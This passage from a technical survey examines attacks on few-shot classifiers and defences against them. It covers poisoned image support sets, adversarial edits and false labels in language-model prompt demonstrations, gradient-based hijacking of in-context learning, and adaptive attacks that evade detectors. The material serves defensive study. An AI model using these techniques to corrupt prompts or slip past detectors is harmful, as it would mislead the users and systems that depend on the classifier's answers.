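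With so few supports, a prototype may lie far from the true class centre. They therefore average each support's feature vector $z$ with the centres $\mu_i^b$ of the *m* nearest training classes:

$$\mu = \frac{1}{m+1}\Big(z + \sum_{i=1}^{m}\mu_i^b\Big)$$

They use *m* = 2. With several supports per class, they do this for each one and average the results. A query goes to the class whose centre points in the most similar direction. The accuracies on 5-shot tasks were:

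| Dataset and network | Adversarial querying, clean | Adversarial querying, attacked queries | Simple method, clean | Simple method, attacked queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| miniImageNet, ResNet18 | 59.3% | 32.2% | 61.3% | 33.4% |
| miniImageNet, WideResNet-28-10 | 62.4% | 33.6% | 70.1% | 35.4% |
| CIFAR-FS, ResNet18 | 65.0% | 34.2% | 64.4% | 39.1% |
| CUB, ResNet18 | 68.4% | 37.1% | 71.5% | 44.3% |
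| TieredImageNet, ResNet18 | 66.7% | 43.7% | 68.5% | 44.6% |

The method is simpler to program than adversarial querying but only slightly faster to train. Training the WideResNet took about 90 hours on four GPUs, while adversarial querying took about 100.

Goldblum and colleagues had found the opposite ranking. In their experiments, a Prototypical Network on an extractor with standard adversarial training reached 31.1% clean accuracy and 22.3% on attacked queries, well below adversarial querying. The simple method's averaged weights and adjusted centres account for part of the disagreement. Without them, Subramanya and Pirsiavash got 28.0% on attacked queries from miniImageNet with ResNet18, four points less than adversarial querying. Their clean accuracy still matched that of adversarial querying, so differences in the networks and the length of training probably also matter.

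The adjusted centres might also reduce the effect of a poisoned support. For example, say class A has five supports at 0, class B has five at 10, and there are training classes centred at −1, 1, 9 and 11. If an attacker moves one of A's supports to −40, its two nearest training classes are still those at −1 and 1, so the formula moves it to −13.3. This puts A's centre at −2.7 instead of the −8 given by a plain average, and a query at 3 is still correctly labelled A. But if there are also training classes at −39 and −41, the formula leaves the support at −40 and gives no protection. The real method compares directions, so this example shows only the effect of the averaging.

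When Subramanya and Pirsiavash trained a linear classifier on adversarial versions of the supports, clean accuracy on 1-shot miniImageNet tasks fell only from 42.6% to 42.0%. This fits the MAML results, but again the changes were not designed to cause errors on later queries, and the paper did not test poisoned supports.

### Whether robustness to query attacks protects the supports

The same extractor processes queries and supports, so making it more robust should give some protection against altered supports. Suppose no change within the budget can move an image's features by more than a distance *r*. A prototype then moves by at most *r*, even if the attacker alters every support in the class. In the line example, the query at 3 is 3 away from A's prototype and 7 away from B's. Its label is safe for *r* below 4 if the attacker alters only A's supports, and for *r* below 2 if the attacker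 alters both classes. Trimmed distances can't guarantee this when all five supports are corrupted.

But adversarial querying only trains the network to keep the labels of queries, so their features can still move. Suppose a query attack moves an image of class A from 0 to −20. The image is then 20 away from A's prototype and 30 away from B's, so it keeps its label and adds almost nothing to the training error. But when support poisoning moves all five of A's supports to −20, as in the earlier example, the classifier mislabels the query at 3. The training therefore does little to prevent features from moving away from the rival class, and that movement is enough for an attack on the supports to succeed.

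The five classes change from task to task, so a large movement in most directions in feature space will bring some query close to a wrong class. The training therefore probably limits these movements to some extent. Li and colleagues' penalty on feature differences targets them more directly. Neither group measured how far altered supports move.

A method that computes guaranteed limits could supply *r*. Subramanya and Pirsiavash tried interval bound propagation, which tracks the range of values that each part of a network can take when the pixels vary within the budget. On 1-shot CIFAR-FS tasks, their classifier had a clean accuracy of 37.7% and was guaranteed to label 23.3% of queries correctly under any attack with a budget of 8/255. The same calculation could in principle bound the features of each support, but few users would accept a classifier with such low accuracy.

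A more robust extractor should make feature collisions harder, since the attacker would need a more visible change to bring a support sample close to the chosen query. But even a very robust extractor would help only against small pixel changes, not against a lorry labelled "heron" or a misleading but genuine photograph.

Robust training also takes much more computation than the other defences. Median smoothing and FCert need no training and reduce clean accuracy little or not at all, and the autoencoder must be trained but leaves the extractor unchanged. Tan and colleagues also avoided adversarial samples in training because a defence trained on known attacks may fail against new ones. A user with a frozen CLIP or DINOv2 would have to find or train a robust version, and these networks are far larger than any in the tables above.

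Cleaning the queries with a filter is a poor substitute for robust training. Goldblum and colleagues tried two image-cleaning methods on CIFAR-FS with an ordinary R2D2 classifier. DefenseGAN replaces an image with the nearest one that a generative network can produce, and the other removes noise and then sharpens the result. Clean accuracy fell from 82.8% to 35.2% with both, and accuracy on attacked queries was 28.1% and 23.0%, compared with 44.8% for adversarial querying. These figures don't count against Tan and colleagues' detector, which uses the filtered images only to compute a score.

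FCert might certify fewer predictions when combined with the more robust extractor. Its certificates need classes that lie far apart, and an extractor that loses 15 points of clean accuracy probably separates them less well.

None of the main experiments by Goldblum, Li, Subramanya, Dong and their respective colleagues test an attacker who poisons the support set to make the classifier mislabel later queries. A test could run MetaAttacker, the class-targeted attack and the attack by Oldewage and colleagues against a robust extractor and an ordinary one, then compare the two extractors' accuracy on clean queries. This would take little new work because Goldblum and colleagues, and Subramanya and Pirsiavash, have published their code.

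## Corrupted examples in language-model prompts

A language model acts as a few-shot classifier when its prompt contains labelled examples. Suppose the nature reserve wants to sort visitors' comments into positive and negative ones. The staff write a prompt with a one-line instruction, ten comments with their labels, and a new comment whose label is missing. The ten comments are the support set and the new one is the query. Researchers call this in-context learning, and they call the examples demonstrations. The model's weights don't change. In the notation of Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Demonstration Attacks on Large Language Models*, the prediction is

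$$\hat y = \arg\max_c\ z_c\big(I,\,(x_1,y_1),\dots,(x_N,y_N),\,q\big)$$

where I is the instruction, q is the query and $z_c$ is the model's score for the name of class *c* as the next word.

As with images, each of the few examples can matter a lot, and one corrupted set affects every later prediction. But text is discrete, so an attacker has to search among replacement letters and words instead of making small numerical changes, such as shifting a pixel value by 1/255.

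The model also computes no explicit average, and the order of the examples can matter a lot. However, *Symmetry Reveals Layerwise Dynamics* (2026) found that transformers trained on synthetic tasks behave much like a classifier that moves points towards the averages of similar ones, even with 30% of the labels wrong. This is weak evidence about language models, which have already learned what "positive" means from ordinary text before they receive any examples.

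### Wrong labels

A language model's prior knowledge limits the effect of false labels. Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct eight examples from SST-2, a dataset of positive and negative sentences from film reviews. Accuracy was 90.4% with no examples, 92.5% with correct labels and 47.4% with every label swapped. In a two-class prototype classifier with 92.5% accuracy, swapping all the labels would exchange the two prototypes and reduce accuracy to 7.5%. The language model followed the false labels only about half the time, but its accuracy was still no better than chance.

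Random labels reduce accuracy more on some tasks than on others. In *Data Poisoning for In-context Learning* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2024), they lowered Llama2-7B's accuracy from 88.6% to 82.1% on SST-2, but from 73.1% to 43.6% on a four-emotion dataset of Twitter messages. *Learn to Select* (2025) also concludes, from tests on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, that correct labels matter substantially, contrary to some earlier work.

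Models also use the labels to infer which answers are available. Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, asked six open models with 0.8 to 8 billion parameters to tell descriptions of dogs from descriptions of cats. When all eight examples had the label "cat", the models recognised at most 12% of the dog descriptions, compared with 51% to 86% when the labels were balanced. The largest model, Qwen3-8B, fell from 86% to zero. With seven "cat" labels and one "dog" label, it recognised 42%.

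These figures cover only dog descriptions, so a model that always answered "cat" would still get half of a balanced test right. An image classifier given no dog photographs couldn't answer "dog" either, but the language model's failure is more surprising because most of these models could do the task well without examples. A user can catch this kind of corruption by counting the labels.

### Altered text with correct labels

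Wang, Liu and colleagues keep the labels unchanged and search for small edits to the example texts that lower the model's score for the right answer. The attack reduced LLaMA-7B's accuracy on DBpedia, a 14-topic classification task, from 77.8% to 1.8% with eight examples and from 71.0% to 28.8% with one. Because the attack could edit every example, a longer prompt gave it more text to change. The result therefore doesn't show that adding clean examples makes a prompt more vulnerable.

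The researchers designed each of those attacks for a single query. They also tuned the edits on 15 queries and tested them on new ones. With eight examples in the prompt, accuracy fell from 78.6% to 21.7% on DBpedia and from 93.7% to 55.3% on SST-2, where random guessing would score 50%. On RTE, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy fell only from 63.9% to 57.7%.

The attacker in He and colleagues' study doesn't know the user's model or queries. The attacker edits the examples on an open model, changing at most five words, characters or tokens (pieces of words) in each, so as to disturb the model's internal vectors. If $h_l(x)$ is the vector at layer *l* for example *x*, the goal is

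$$\max_{x'}\ \min_l\ \left\lVert \frac{h_l(x)}{\lVert h_l(x)\rVert_2}-\frac{h_l(x')}{\lVert h_l(x')\rVert_2}\right\rVert_2$$

Because of the minimum, the edited text x′ has to change the vectors at every layer. This resembles moving an image's features, except that the attacker doesn't aim for a particular wrong class.

Replacing words with synonyms lowered Llama2-7B's SST-2 accuracy from 88.6% to 18.5% when the attacker prepared the edits on that same model. An accuracy so far below 50% is suspicious because nothing in the objective favours the wrong label. Many of the errors are probably outputs other than "positive" or "negative". A classifier that compares only the scores of the permitted labels would probably lose less accuracy.

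The attack also works when the attacker controls only part of the data. Accuracy fell by more than 7 points when 10% of the available examples were altered. Each prompt contained five examples drawn at random, so about 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%, of the prompts would have contained at least one altered example. Accuracy on those prompts must have fallen by about 17 points on average.

In *Hijacking Large Language Models via Adversarial In-Context Learning*, Zhou, Qiang and colleagues (2023) study an attacker who has the model's weights and wants the model to answer "positive" every time. The attacker uses gradients to choose a few words to add to each example. The table shows how many negative SST-2 reviews each model labelled correctly with eight examples in the prompt. It also includes a simpler word-level attack for comparison.

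| Model | Clean examples | Simpler attack | Gradient-based attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-6.7b | 93.0% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| Vicuna-7b | 82.6% | 80.0% | 0.8% |
| LLaMA-13b | 90.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8b | 81.0% | 84.8% | 0.0% |

### Whether newer models are less affected

The simpler attack fails on Llama 3.1, the newest model in the table, but the gradient-based one succeeds completely. He and colleagues found a similar pattern with examples prepared on Llama2-7B. On SST-2, these reduced the accuracy of other open models by more than 30%, while the most effective type of edit lowered GPT-3.5's accuracy by about 20 points and GPT-4's by about 14. Newer and larger models therefore seem to resist crude or transferred attacks better, but there is much less reason to think they resist an attacker who has their weights.

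More recent evidence on model size is mixed. In *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026) changed the inputs of examples and labeled the new inputs correctly. These examples are the textual counterpart of the genuine but misleading photographs that Agarwal and colleagues found. Despite their correct labels, they lowered accuracy, especially in smaller models and when they made up more of the prompt. In Liu's experiments, however, giving every example the same label hurt the largest model most.

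Larger models may also be more vulnerable to consistently false labels, because they are better at learning a new rule from examples. Krishna Kumar cites earlier work in which models the size of GPT-3 could eventually adopt swapped labels, while smaller ones couldn't. Krishna Kumar tested models with at most 12 billion parameters and Liu tested models with at most 8 billion, so we can't tell from either study how the largest current models would behave.

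### Adding clean examples

The defence that Zhou and colleagues propose needs no access to the model's weights:

1. Take a few trusted examples of the same task, such as two.
2. Put them in the prompt before or after the suspect examples.
3. Classify the query with the longer prompt.

The table shows the share of negative SST-2 reviews labelled correctly when the gradient-based attack had altered four examples. The word filter, Onion, removes words that look out of place. The last column, taken from the same paper's tests without an attack, shows the result with only two clean examples.

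| Model | Attacked | Clean examples before | Clean examples after | Word filter | Two clean examples alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-6.7b | 2.0% | 56.0% | 33.8% | 17.6% | 87.8% |
| Vicuna-7b | 19.0% | 69.6% | 17.8% | 67.4% | 81.2% |
| LLaMA-13b | 13.4% | 68.4% | 13.2% | 23.6% | 76.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8b | 8.2% | 41.8% | 43.8% | 8.0% | 86.0% |

For Vicuna, placing the clean examples first recovers most of the lost accuracy, while placing them last recovers none. Placing them first was better in seven of the eight combinations of model and dataset, but Zhou and colleagues don't explain why. An average of the examples, by contrast, would not depend on their order.

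Judging by the last column, anyone who has two trusted examples and can delete the suspect ones should do that instead of using the defence. The defence makes sense in the situation Zhou and colleagues have in mind, where a model's publisher puts the corrupted examples in a part of the prompt that users can't see, or when a user doesn't know that anything is wrong. Even with the defence, Llama 3.1 mislabels more than half of the negative SST-2 reviews.

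### Filtering by perplexity

Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a language model. For a text of *n* tokens it is

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(t_i\mid t_1,\dots,t_{i-1})\Big)$$

where *p* is the probability that the model gives to token $t_i$ after the tokens before it. A user scores many clean texts, sets a threshold that few of them exceed, and discards any example above it. Misspellings and stray words tend to raise the score.

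He and colleagues report the average surprise per token, the logarithm of perplexity. On SST-2 it was 5.48 for clean texts, 6.66 after synonym replacement, 7.45 after character changes and 7.75 after the attacker added tokens at the end. They report spreads of around 1. If these describe variation between individual texts and the scores are normally distributed, a threshold that wrongly flags 5% of clean texts would catch about 63% of the texts with added tokens but only 16% of those with synonyms.

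A stricter perplexity threshold catches more corrupted examples but also discards good ones. *MemPoison* (2026) measured this for texts that AI agents store in memory. Lowering the threshold from 200 to 75 cut one attack's success rate from 39% to zero, but accuracy fell from 89% to 75%.

Scoring the whole prompt is worse, because a few odd words hardly change the average over a long text. Zhou and colleagues found no significant increase in the perplexity of whole prompts under their attack. They also tested Onion, which checks individual words, and it wasn't reliable either. Onion helped Vicuna almost as much as clean examples did, but it didn't help Llama 3.1.

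The score also doesn't measure whether a label is right. A fluent complaint labelled "positive" has ordinary perplexity, so this filter would miss it, just as an image filter misses a lorry labelled "heron".

### Paraphrasing

Paraphrasing comes closest to the image filters. Another language model rewrites each example in its own words, and the user puts the new text in the prompt with the old label. He and colleagues had GPT-4 do this and measured Llama2-7B's accuracy before and after:

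| Type of edit | SST-2 before | SST-2 after | AG News before | AG News after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean) | 88.6% | 83.1% | 73.2% | 70.6% |
| Synonyms | 18.5% | 52.1% | 13.6% | 38.2% |
| Characters | 26.8% | 60.2% | 19.4% | 47.2% |
| Added tokens | 20.4% | 80.2% | 11.9% | 64.3% |
| Random labels only | 82.1% | 85.4% | 57.0% | 55.7% |

AG News has four topics, so guessing would give about 25% accuracy. Paraphrasing removes most of the damage from added tokens, which don't fit the sentence and tend to disappear in a rewrite. It is much less effective against synonyms, because a faithful paraphrase keeps the altered meaning. After paraphrasing, accuracy on the SST-2 prompts with synonyms is still close to the 50% expected from guessing.

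Paraphrasing lowered accuracy by 5.5 points on clean SST-2 examples and by 2.6 on AG News, but raised it slightly on the other three datasets. It adds little computation because the user has to rewrite the examples only once, but it can't correct a wrong label.

Paraphrasing could also serve as the filter in a textual version of Tan and colleagues' detector, but He and colleagues didn't try this. Synonyms would probably be hard to detect this way too, since they partly survive paraphrasing.

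### Voting over groups of examples

The previous three defences give no guarantee. Voting can give one if each prompt holds a separate part of the examples, as in DPA:

1. Divide the examples into G groups that don't overlap, with every label in each group.
2. Build one prompt from each group, using the same instruction and query.
3. Record the label that the model gives for each prompt.
4. Return the most common label.

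With five positive and five negative comments, the reserve can make five pairs. Suppose all five prompts give the label "negative" when the examples are clean. Two corrupted comments can change at most two of these votes, so "negative" still wins by three to two. If both comments are in the same pair, they can change only one vote. The worst results for the correct label are:

| Votes with clean examples | 1 corrupted | 2 corrupted | 3 corrupted |
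|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 0 | 4 to 1 | 3 to 2 | 2 to 3 |
| 4 to 1 | 3 to 2 | 2 to 3 | 1 to 4 |
| 3 to 2 | 2 to 3 | 1 to 4 | 0 to 5 |

In general, if the winning label has *a* votes and the runner-up has *b*, T corrupted examples can at worst turn these into *a* − T and *b* + T. The result is safe if

$$a-b > 2T$$

The argument doesn't depend on how the attacker alters an example, so it also covers false labels and synonyms. But it requires a clean instruction and a model that always gives the same answer to the same prompt. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) proves a similar result for a committee of models, whose vote keeps the same label under every permitted change if more than half of the models keep that label.

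The attack studies by Wang, He, Zhou and their colleagues didn't test voting, so the best measurements come from related problems. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) trained 20 models on separate parts of a dataset and had them vote on each token. When an attacker had altered 10% of the data, voting reduced one attack's success rate from 35.7% to 1.49%. With that much altered data, most of the 20 parts probably contained some, in which case the counting argument would guarantee nothing. Voting can evidently help a lot even without a guarantee, at least with training data.

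The main drawback is that each prompt contains fewer examples. *Scaling In-Context Demonstrations with Structured Attention* (2023) reports that combining prompts that each contain one example usually works less well than its comparison method and soon stops improving as examples are added. Larger groups, such as eight examples per prompt, gave better results. But when the total number of examples is fixed, larger groups mean fewer votes and therefore a weaker guarantee.

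Small groups may also be missing one of the labels. If the reserve paired its ten comments at random, an average of 44% of the pairs would contain only one label, and Liu's results suggest that the model would then tend to repeat that label. Including every label in every group avoids this but limits the number of groups to K, the number of examples per class. With K = 5, voting can withstand at most two corrupted examples in the whole set, while FCert on text embeddings can withstand up to two in each class.

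How a method combines the answers matters too. *Exploring Demonstration Ensembling for In-context Learning* (2023) splits six examples into three groups and combines the label probabilities, while *Scaling In-Context Demonstrations with Structured Attention* averages the raw scores. Raw scores have no fixed limits, so one group can outweigh the others. If "negative" leads by 2 points in two clean groups and trails by 10 in a corrupted one, averaging puts it 2 points behind, but a majority vote would still choose it.

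## Testing the defences against an attacker who knows them

The attacker in Tan and colleagues' experiments knew the classifier's architecture, weights and support set, but the attack did not account for the filter or the score U. The AUROC values of up to 0.999 therefore measure how well the detector catches attackers who don't know about it.

An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence it faces. It is the fairer test because the detector's method is public and the attacker acts after the defender has chosen it. No adaptive test of this detector seems to have been published. Tan and colleagues proposed future tests against black-box attackers, who know less than the attacker they had already tested against. In 2021 they added weaker versions of their two attacks, but no stronger ones.

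### What an informed attacker would have to achieve

The attacker has to corrupt the photographs so that the classifier mislabels real herons while U stays below the threshold τ. The user filters the photographs only to compute U and classifies with the originals, so the attack can work even if filtering would remove the corruption.

Whether these two aims conflict depends on how much of the attacker's change the filter removes. In the line example, class A's supports belong at 0, B's prototype is at 10, and A's queries are spread evenly from −5 to 5. Suppose the attacker moves all five of A's supports a distance *d* away from B, and the filter undoes a share *s* of that shift without disturbing anything else. The held-out support then lies *sd* from the average of the filtered ones, so

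$$U = s\,d \le \tau \quad\Longrightarrow\quad d \le \frac{\tau}{s}$$

With τ = 1, the most an undetected attacker can do is:

| Share of the change that the filter removes | Largest undetected shift | Boundary between A and B | A's queries mislabelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 4.5 | 5% |
| 50% | 2 | 4 | 10% |
| 20% | 5 | 2.5 | 25% |
| 10% | 10 | 0 | 50% |
| 5% | 20 | −5 | 100% |

If the filter removes every adversarial change, an attacker who stays undetected can do very little harm. But a change that survives the filter keeps U low and still does its full damage, so the attacker only has to find such a change. How well the detector works against an informed attacker depends on how hard that is within the pixel budget.

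An attacker who knows the defences may still have some difficulty, because the changes have to work whichever photograph the detector holds out, and mislead the classifier about queries and rival classes the attacker hasn't seen. The autoencoder may also be harder to get past than a median filter, because a change that survives it might have to resemble natural image content, but nobody has measured either effect.

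### What happened to similar detectors

Researchers have tested defences this way for longer in ordinary image classification. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten detectors from seven papers. Six did significantly worse than their designers had believed, even against a strong attack that wasn't designed to evade them. When the attack was tailored to each detector, it evaded all ten. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs of ten kinds of object, the altered images still looked the same as the originals.

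One of the ten defences blurred each image before classifying it. This corrected 80% of the adversarial images that had only just crossed into the wrong class. Images that the network misclassified with more confidence were still misclassified after the blur, but making them required changes about three times as large. An attack that took the blur into account did not need these larger changes.

This matters for Tan and colleagues' variant of the Carlini–Wagner attack, which required a wrong class to lead by only 0.1 in the classifier's scores. Their weaker versions required no lead. Tan and colleagues took their median and bit-reduction filters from a detector called feature squeezing. Sharma and Chen (2018), in *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength*, showed on two datasets that strengthening existing attacks was enough to get past this detector in ordinary classification.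 The concern applies less to PGD, which raises the error as far as the pixel budget allows and which the support-set detector caught even more reliably.

The detector that held up best in Carlini and Wagner's tests randomly switched off parts of the network and checked whether the predictions varied. It caught 95% of ordinary attacks on CIFAR-10. Their first attack tailored to this detector mostly failed, because the detector still caught 60% of the images. A better-designed attack then succeeded 98% of the time, although on CIFAR-10 it needed changes about five times as large as on an unprotected network. A single failed tailored attack is therefore weak evidence that a defence works.

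Tan and colleagues' detector also chooses the held-out photograph at random. With five photographs there are only five choices, and an attacker can prepare for all of them. This randomness probably adds much less protection than randomness inside the network.

### The same filters under attack

Feature squeezing is the ordinary detector most like Tan and colleagues' own. *Feature Squeezing Mitigates and Detects Carlini/Wagner Adversarial Examples* cautions that effective attacks may still exist despite the method's success in experiments. A month later, He, Wei and colleagues (2017) reported such attacks in *Adversarial Example Defenses*.

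He et al. attacked the full version of the detector, which combines median smoothing with a reduction in the number of colour levels. They drew 100 images each from CIFAR-10 and from the handwritten digits of MNIST, and kept those that the classifier got right. Against attackers who were unaware of the detector, a version that used only median smoothing had judged 98.8% of MNIST images and 87.5% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. For every image they tried, He et al. found an altered version that the classifier mislabelled and the full detector passed.

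The table shows how large the changes had to be, measured as the square root of the summed squared changes in colour values, which run from 0 to 1. The first five rows are for images that stay misclassified after filtering, and the last two are for the complete detector.

| Filter or detector | Dataset | Change needed without it | Change needed with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median, 2 × 2 | CIFAR-10 | 0.214 | 0.205 |
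| Median, 2 × 2 | MNIST | 1.38 | 1.57 |
| Median, 5 × 5 | MNIST | 1.38 | 0.612 |
| Colour values cut to 6 bits | MNIST | 1.38 | 1.33 |
| Colour values cut to 3 bits | CIFAR-10 | 0.214 | 0.945 |
| Complete detector | CIFAR-10 | 0.214 | 0.601 |
| Complete detector | MNIST | 1.38 | 4.76 |

Tan and colleagues used the 2 × 2 median filter and, in their main comparison, 6 bits. Neither made the attack much harder here, and the largest median filter made it easier. On CIFAR-10, the attacker got past the complete detector with a typical change of about 3 steps out of 255 per colour value, well within the 12 that Tan's attacker was allowed. On MNIST, it took about 43 steps. Carlini and Wagner judged that people begin to notice changes to MNIST digits at a distortion of 3.81, a fifth less than this attack needed, although He and colleagues call the change very small. So the detector forced the attacker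 to make visible changes to simple black-and-white digits, but not to photographs.

The detector's scores on CIFAR-10 are also relevant to whether the attacker's two aims conflict. The evading images scored 0.168 on average, compared with 0.225 for the clean originals. Filtering therefore changed the outputs less for the evading images than for the clean ones, so lowering the threshold would mainly have added false alarms.

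Adding more detectors helped little. He et al. combined three other detectors designed by different groups. An attacker needed a change of 0.18 to evade all three at once, compared with 0.11 to fool an unprotected network.

Tan and colleagues took their code for total variation minimisation from a 2018 defence by Guo and colleagues, which cleans images before classification. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) reduced that defence's accuracy on ImageNet to 0% by changing pixel values, typically by only about 1.3 steps out of 255.

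Defences that use rounding or random choices can do well in their designers' own tests because they can leave an attack such as PGD without a useful gradient, so it stalls even though harmful images exist nearby. "Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" examined nine defences from one 2018 conference and found that seven depended on this effect. Its new attacks defeated six of them completely and one partly. Adversarial training did not depend on the effect, and it kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against attacks with a budget of about 8/255.

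The autoencoder is a neural network, so an attacker can compute gradients through it as usual. It detected the published attacks best, but that is weak evidence of how hard it would be to evade. Keeping it secret might not help much. Carlini and Wagner often succeeded by attacking a substitute they had trained themselves, and an attacker could train a substitute autoencoder on public images.

This record is good evidence that median smoothing would fail against an informed attacker who controls all five photographs, since both the filter and the type of score are nearly the same. It is weaker evidence about the feature-preserving autoencoder, which none of these studies attacked. It also doesn't show how much damage an undetected support set would do, because an attack on a single image may not carry over to new queries.

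### Where the trimmed-distance guarantee stops

Trimmed distances don't need this kind of test within the limits of their guarantee, because it covers a fully informed attacker, including attacks not yet invented. Wang and colleagues argue that defences without a proof lead to a cycle in which attackers break each defence and defenders build a new one.

The guarantee does not cover attacks on more samples than the certified number. With five photographs per class, an informed attacker's best response is therefore to corrupt three. This requires more access to the user's photographs but no new technique.

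However, an attacker who alters more samples than the certified number may still fail. Wang and colleagues prove that one more sample can be enough, but their proof assumes the attacker can replace a photograph with anything. An attacker who can change each colour value by only 12 steps might not be able to move the features far enough, so the guarantee may understate how robust the classifier is against such an attacker.

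The proof also assumes that no attacker has tampered with the feature extractor. Wang and colleagues cite attacks that corrupt a foundation model's training data. They consider most of these a limited threat to their results, because the targeted ones change the features of only a few chosen samples and the broad ones require control of the entire training set. This is less reassuring for a user who cares about one particular picture, since it could be one of the chosen samples.

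### Choosing τ without examples of attacks

Setting τ from clean support sets alone fixes the false alarm rate but leaves the detection rate unknown.

Even the false alarm rate is uncertain if the user tries only a few sets. With 100 clean sets, a 5% cut-off depends on the five highest scores, and the true rate could easily be from about 2% to 10%. Drawing 10,000 sets reduces the standard error to about 0.2 percentage points. Drawing that many is feasible because the classes used to train the feature extractor usually have hundreds of images each.

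A bigger problem is that the filter may strongly affect clean but unusual photographs. Suppose the reserve's heron pictures come from a night camera and are full of grain. Median smoothing removes the grain, which may shift the features much more than smoothing a sharp daytime picture would. The set would then get a high U although nobody has tampered with it, and replacement pictures from the same camera would probably raise the alarm again.

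An average false alarm rate can hide this. If 90% of classes have a rate of 1% and the other 10% have a rate of 41%, the average is 5%. Tan and colleagues report averages over classes, so their results don't show whether a few classes cause most of the false alarms. This question matters more for few-shot classifiers than for ordinary ones because they are meant for rare subjects and unusual images. The reserve could reduce the problem by setting τ with pictures of other animals from the same night camera.

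### How many alarms are real

In the earlier example, with 1 corrupted set in 100, about one alarm in six was real. In general, let π be the share of support sets that are corrupted, D the share of corrupted sets that the detector catches, and F the false alarm rate. The share of alarms that are real is

$$\frac{\pi D}{\pi D + (1-\pi)F}$$

Suppose 1 set in 1,000 is corrupted, and the detector flags 95% of corrupted sets and 5% of clean ones. Out of 100,000 sets, it flags 95 of the 100 corrupted sets and 4,995 of the 99,900 clean ones. Only 95 of the 5,090 flagged sets, or about 1 in 54, are corrupted.

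If replacing five photographs takes five minutes, the users together spend about four and a half hours for each corrupted set they remove.

A stricter threshold improves the ratio but misses more attacks. The table assumes that the scores of clean and corrupted sets follow bell curves of equal width and, as before, that 1 set in 1,000 is corrupted. The two AUROC values are the highest and lowest that Tan and colleagues report for U with the autoencoder.

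| False alarm rate | Corrupted sets caught, AUROC 0.999 | Real alarms, AUROC 0.999 | Corrupted sets caught, AUROC 0.942 | Real alarms, AUROC 0.942 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 99.7% | 1 in 51 | 72% | 1 in 71 |
| 1% | 98% | 1 in 11 | 46% | 1 in 23 |
| 0.1% | 90% | 1 in 2 | 19% | 1 in 6 |

The two detectors differ most at low false alarm rates, which users would want. The bottom row depends heavily on the tails of the score distributions, and real scores may have longer tails than bell curves. Carlini and Wagner recommend that anyone who proposes a detector report at least its detection rate at a 1% false alarm rate, but Tan and colleagues give only AUROC.

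A set that raises no alarm is less likely to be corrupted than one that hasn't been checked. In the example with 95% detection, 5 of the 94,910 sets that pass are corrupted, so the risk falls from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 19,000.

All these figures are for an attacker who ignores the detector. If an informed attacker's sets raise an alarm 5% of the time, as clean sets do, an alarm does not change the probability that a set came from that attacker. If the attacker's sets score lower than clean ones, as the evading images did on CIFAR-10, a flagged set is less likely than average to have come from the attacker.

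### What the published tests leave out

To save computation, Tan and colleagues used only half of the test classes in miniImageNet and CUB. For each attack and classifier, that still gave 500 corrupted sets from miniImageNet and 1,250 from CUB. However, sets from the same class resemble one another, so they provide less evidence than the same number of sets from different classes.

All the tasks were 5-way 5-shot with small feature extractors, and nobody has published results for the detector on a frozen CLIP or DINOv2. The results may not carry over. In Carlini and Wagner's experiments, the detector that worked best on MNIST was useless on CIFAR-10.

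Neither of the simple defences works when a class has a single example. A user who had a second, trusted photograph could use it as the support sample and discard the doubtful one, so they would not need to filter the doubtful one and check whether the trusted photograph's scores change.

### A test that would settle the question

A convincing test would have to measure how much damage an attacker can do without raising an alarm. Attack success and detection rate are misleading when reported separately. Suppose an ordinary attack mislabels 95% of heron queries and the detector catches 90% of its support sets, while an adaptive attack mislabels only 60% but the detector catches 10%. If the two rates are independent, the ordinary attack gets 9.5% of queries wrong undetected and the adaptive one gets 54% wrong. The figure to report is therefore the undetected success rate,

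$$P\big(U \le \tau\ \text{ and }\ \hat y \neq t\big)$$

where *t* is the attacked class and $\hat y$ is the predicted label of a clean query from that class.

The test could run as follows:

1. Fix the filter, the number of splits and τ before any attack, using clean sets from classes that don't appear in the test. Use thresholds with 5% and 1% false alarms.
2. Run the detector on a frozen CLIP and DINOv2 as well as on the three original classifiers. Include every test class of miniImageNet and CUB, and at least one dataset of a very different kind, such as medical scans.
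3. Measure false alarms separately for each class, on many clean sets. Showing with 95% confidence that a rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 independent clean sets without a single alarm.
4. Attack with the same pixel budget at four levels of knowledge: the original attack, a stronger version that still ignores the detector, an attack by someone who knows the method but not the trained autoencoder, and one by someone who knows everything.
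5. Repeat each attack with one to five corrupted photographs per class, averaging U over all five splits.
6. Let people outside the original team design the adaptive attacks, and publish the code. Seven of the ten detectors that Carlini and Wagner studied had no public code, so they had to rebuild them.

The test also has to show that the attacks were strong enough. Athalye and colleagues list several signs that an attack failed because it stalled, not because the defence stopped it. One-step attacks should not beat attacks that take many steps, and attackers without the weights should not beat attackers who have them. Random search should not find harmful images that the gradient-based attack misses. A larger pixel budget should raise the success rate, and an unlimited one should bring it to 100%. If any of these checks fails, a low undetected success rate is weak evidence that the defence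 works.

If the fully informed attacker does as much undetected damage as an attacker with the same budget and no detector to evade, the detector is useful only against people who don't know about it. If the undetected success rate stays close to the classifier's ordinary error rate, the detector works, at least for the models tested. The attacker might also succeed but need changes of 40 steps instead of 12. A user who looked at the five photographs would probably notice changes that large, so the detector would still be worth running.
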